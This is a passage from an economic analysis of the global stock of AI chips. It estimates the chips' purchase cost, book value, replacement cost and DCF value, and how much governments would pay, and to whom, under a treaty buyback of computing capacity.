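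A better method is to add up what buyers paid for each type of chip. Epoch AI's sales table does this by quarter, but it covers only part of the last quarter of 2025 for Nvidia and Google and none of it for AMD. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the full quarter's shipments as about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, 3 million more than the table. Valuing the difference at each designer's recent prices adds about $41 billion.

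| Year of sale | H100-equivalents | Purchase cost | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 million | $10 billion | $35,500 |
| 2023 | 1.3 million | $32 billion | $24,900 |
| 2024 | 5.3 million | $108 billion | $20,300 |
| 2025 | 14.2 million | $195 billion | $13,800 |
| Total to the end of 2025 | 21 million | $345 billion | $16,400 |
| 2026, projected | 35 million | $330–490 billion | $9,400–13,800 |
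| Total to the end of 2026 | 56 million | $675–835 billion | $12,000–14,800 |

The total for 2025 is close to Epoch AI's figure. *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts the chips sold by then at 20 million H100-equivalents. At $25,000 each, 21 million H100s would have cost $526 billion, about 50% more than buyers paid.

The 2026 row is a projection. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, sales would rise from 14.2 million in 2025 to 35 million in 2026. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* supports the projection, separately reporting that total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. That growth would put the stock at about 55 million by the end of 2026. An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3 times a year would give 68 million, but the period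 it covers includes the exceptional growth of 2023.

The cost of those chips is less certain. If a unit of computing cost as much in 2026 as in 2025, buyers spent about $490 billion. If its cost fell by a third, as it did between 2024 and 2025, they spent about $330 billion. More expensive memory makes the higher figure more likely, while a shift towards Google's cheaper chips makes the lower one more likely. Google's supplier was shipping those chips in large numbers by the autumn. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that it shipped about 800,000 in a single quarter.

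Epoch AI does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but this barely affects the bill because all the chips sold in 2022 cost only $10 billion. Chips that have been delivered but not yet installed are a larger problem, since they have a market price but earn no rent. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running.

### A check against capital spending

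Companies report their capital spending but not how much of it goes on AI chips. Microsoft spent about $110 billion in 2025, Google about $90 billion, Meta $72 billion and Oracle about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Together that is about $307 billion. (Amazon spends heavily on warehouses, so its total is less useful here.)

Epoch AI also estimates each company's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales. The four shares add up to about half, or roughly $77 billion of the Nvidia chips in the sales table for 2025. Google's own chips bring the total to about $90 billion, or 29% of the four companies' capital spending. That percentage is plausible because the rest of the spending has to cover servers, networks, buildings, power equipment and everything unrelated to AI.

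The test is not fully independent, because Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's Nvidia purchases partly to fit Meta's capital spending. But it does rule out valuing Google's chips at H100 prices. In 2025 Google received chips of its own design equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s. At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, they would have cost $71 billion, nearly four-fifths of everything Google invested that year. Disclosures by its supplier, Broadcom, suggest it spent $12 billion to $13 billion on them.

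### The world's bill

The table applies each measure to the projected stock of chips at the end of 2026. It assumes that buyers received each year's chips in the middle of that year.

| Measure | Assumption | World total |
|---|---|---|
| Book value | Six-year life | $530–670 billion |
| Book value | Five-year life | $500–640 billion |
| Book value | Three-year life | $390–520 billion |
| Fair market value | Chips from 2026 keep 80–100% of their price, older ones 50–80% | $440–760 billion |
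| Replacement cost | Same computing capacity at 2026 prices | $530–780 billion |
| Depreciated replacement cost | Six-year life | $440–650 billion |
| DCF | Income at five-year contract rates | $0.5–2.0 trillion |

The ranges reflect different assumptions about prices but leave out other sources of uncertainty. Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips and quarters could typically be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, although some of those errors should cancel out in a total.

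Moving from a six-year to a three-year depreciation schedule cut the single cluster's book value from $1.56 billion to zero. The same change cuts the book value of the world's chips by only about a quarter, because well over half of the computing capacity is less than a year old. The choice of schedule therefore matters a great deal to individual owners but much less to a finance ministry.

Market value is the hardest of the cost-based rows to support, because its percentages are assumptions. The only evidence for them is that used H100s sell for 60% to 80% of the average price that Epoch AI gives for new ones. There is no comparable record for used B300s, and Google's chips have rarely been for sale. Nobody could sell the world's entire stock at these prices. But a court would probably value each owner's chips as if that owner alone were selling, since only the treaty would bring them all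 to market together.

The DCF row uses five-year contracts because nobody could rent out every chip in the world at this month's rate. These contracts bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million per megawatt a year. A megawatt powers about 480 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 1,200 H100s, so the world's stock would draw about 46 gigawatts if it were all Blackwell. If a B300, which draws twice as much power as an H100, also costs twice as much to run, running costs are about $6.7 million per megawatt a year. Subtracting those costs from revenue and discounting the result at 12% over five years, roughly the stock's average remaining life on a six-year schedule, gives a value of $0.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

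That range deserves little weight. The low end is close to the cost-based measures, as one would expect where competition keeps profits down. The high end assumes that every chip earns what the best long contracts pay. Much of the income is a return on buildings and power connections, and many chips earn no rent because their owners use them to rank adverts or answer searches.

The other rows leave out the buildings. Huang's figure works out to $104,000 for a chip and its share of a data centre, and a Blackwell chip at $43,000 is about 41% of that. If a treaty left the sites useless and governments paid for them too, the cost could more than double.

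### Who would receive the money

Most of the payments would go to the five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Google alone owns about a quarter, and Chinese companies own just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI compiled these figures to study who controls computing and advises against using them to value companies' assets. Officials could use them to plan a budget, but they would need invoices before paying a claim.

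Google's own chips made up about 18% of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025 but only 7% of the purchase cost. Under a book-value rule, Google would therefore receive about a third as much as other owners for the same amount of computing. It would receive much more under replacement cost if the valuer used Nvidia's prices, and it could argue for them because Nvidia's chips are what most other companies can buy. That argument will weaken once Google's chips have a market price. Anthropic planned to buy large numbers of them in 2026, and a valuer could use those sales as comparisons.

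Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If each government paid for the chips on its own territory, the United States would pay roughly $380 billion to $480 billion, based on six-year book value. A coalition that wanted to share the cost more evenly would have to agree on a separate formula.

China's share is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Replacing 660,000 would cost about $9 billion at $13,800 each, the average cost in 2025. China would have to decide whether to pay the holders, and the United States might object to a treaty that rewarded people for evading its export controls.

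MIRI's draft would not require governments to buy all of these chips, since its buyback mainly targets clusters of about 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. Nobody has published a good count of those clusters. If they held 1% of the world's capacity, replacing them would cost about $5 billion to $8 billion. The bill would be much larger if the owners of the big data centres could claim the income they lost under the new limits.
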